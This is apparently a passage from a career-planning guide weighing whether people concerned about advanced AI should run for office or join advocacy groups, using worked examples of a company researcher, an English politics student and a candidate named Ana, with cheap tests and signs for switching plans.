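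Those figures are too close to settle the choice, so timing should decide it. A seat won in 2028 would give her a vote from around January 2029, while her leverage inside the company could disappear in 2027. She should use that leverage now by asking for a specific test before the next release and signing any staff letter under her own name. She could also offer to explain the technology to a legislator's staff, within the limits of her confidentiality agreement.

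If her company still depends on its researchers at the end of 2027, she will have time for a longer plan. She might apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models, where a civil service post wouldn't tie her to a party. Former employees of frontier developers are also credible advocates, so she could still use what she had learned if she left the company later. She would have to weigh a large pay cut, and perhaps the company shares that gave her a reason to stay quiet.

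### A student outside the United States

Callum is a 20-year-old politics student in England. He can't hold federal office in the United States, but he could stand for Parliament at the next election. He puts his chance of winning in 2029 at 1 in 500. At those odds, running would be worth about 0.06 points, less than the 0.1 points for even a modest role in a campaign.

His next steps should be almost the same under every forecast. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, only what he does as a student can matter, so he should volunteer with a group that briefs MPs and write to his own MP. If it arrives in 2050, he will be 44, and these contacts could help him get a job with an MP, then a council seat and perhaps a parliamentary candidacy in the 2030s. Most MPs worked for 15 years or more before entering Parliament, so he loses little by not standing in 2029.

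He worries that the companies he wants to influence are American. A job at the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, might bring him closer to those companies than a backbench seat would. He would need more technical knowledge than his politics degree is likely to give him. He can take one statistics course next term to find out whether he enjoys learning that kind of material.

### Cheap tests and signs to switch

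Ana can learn a lot before she gives up her job at the hospital. She could knock on doors for another candidate on four weekends and see whether she wants to go back for a fifth. She could ask ten people she knows to pledge $100 each to a possible campaign. If she can't bring herself to ask, or nine of them refuse, she has learned something about *p* and given up almost nothing. The local party chair could tell her who else may run and whether the sitting senator plans to retire.

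Joining is just as easy to test. Ana could ask 20 colleagues to call their state senators about one AI bill and count how many do it. She could also write two pages on the bill and show them to a legislator's aide. If the aide asks for a second meeting, she may be good at this work. If a group has no use for her after three months of volunteering, her time there adds little, and she should try another group before deciding that joining doesn't suit her.

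Ana should write down in advance what would make her leave the race, because a candidate surrounded by supporters finds it hard to stop. One reason to leave would be if a stronger candidate who would fight for the same safeguard entered, since *s* would then fall towards zero. Ana could offer to endorse that candidate in return for a public promise to introduce the bill. Another reason would be if she had raised only half of her fundraising target six months before the primary, especially if staying in would mean borrowing against her house.

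Other signs favor a switch from joining to running. The incumbent may retire, or Ana's coalition may have a finished bill and no legislator willing to introduce it. Local leaders who barely know her may start asking whether she would run. The case for running is stronger still if her group has more volunteers than it can use, because her departure would then do it little harm.

She should also redo the calculation when the evidence on timing changes, perhaps once a year. If Lifland's superhuman AI researcher doesn't exist by the end of 2027, she can give more weight to plans that take a decade. If it seems only months away, she should drop any plan that starts with taking office in 2029 and work on whichever decision will be made soonest, even if that means going back to calling her senator.
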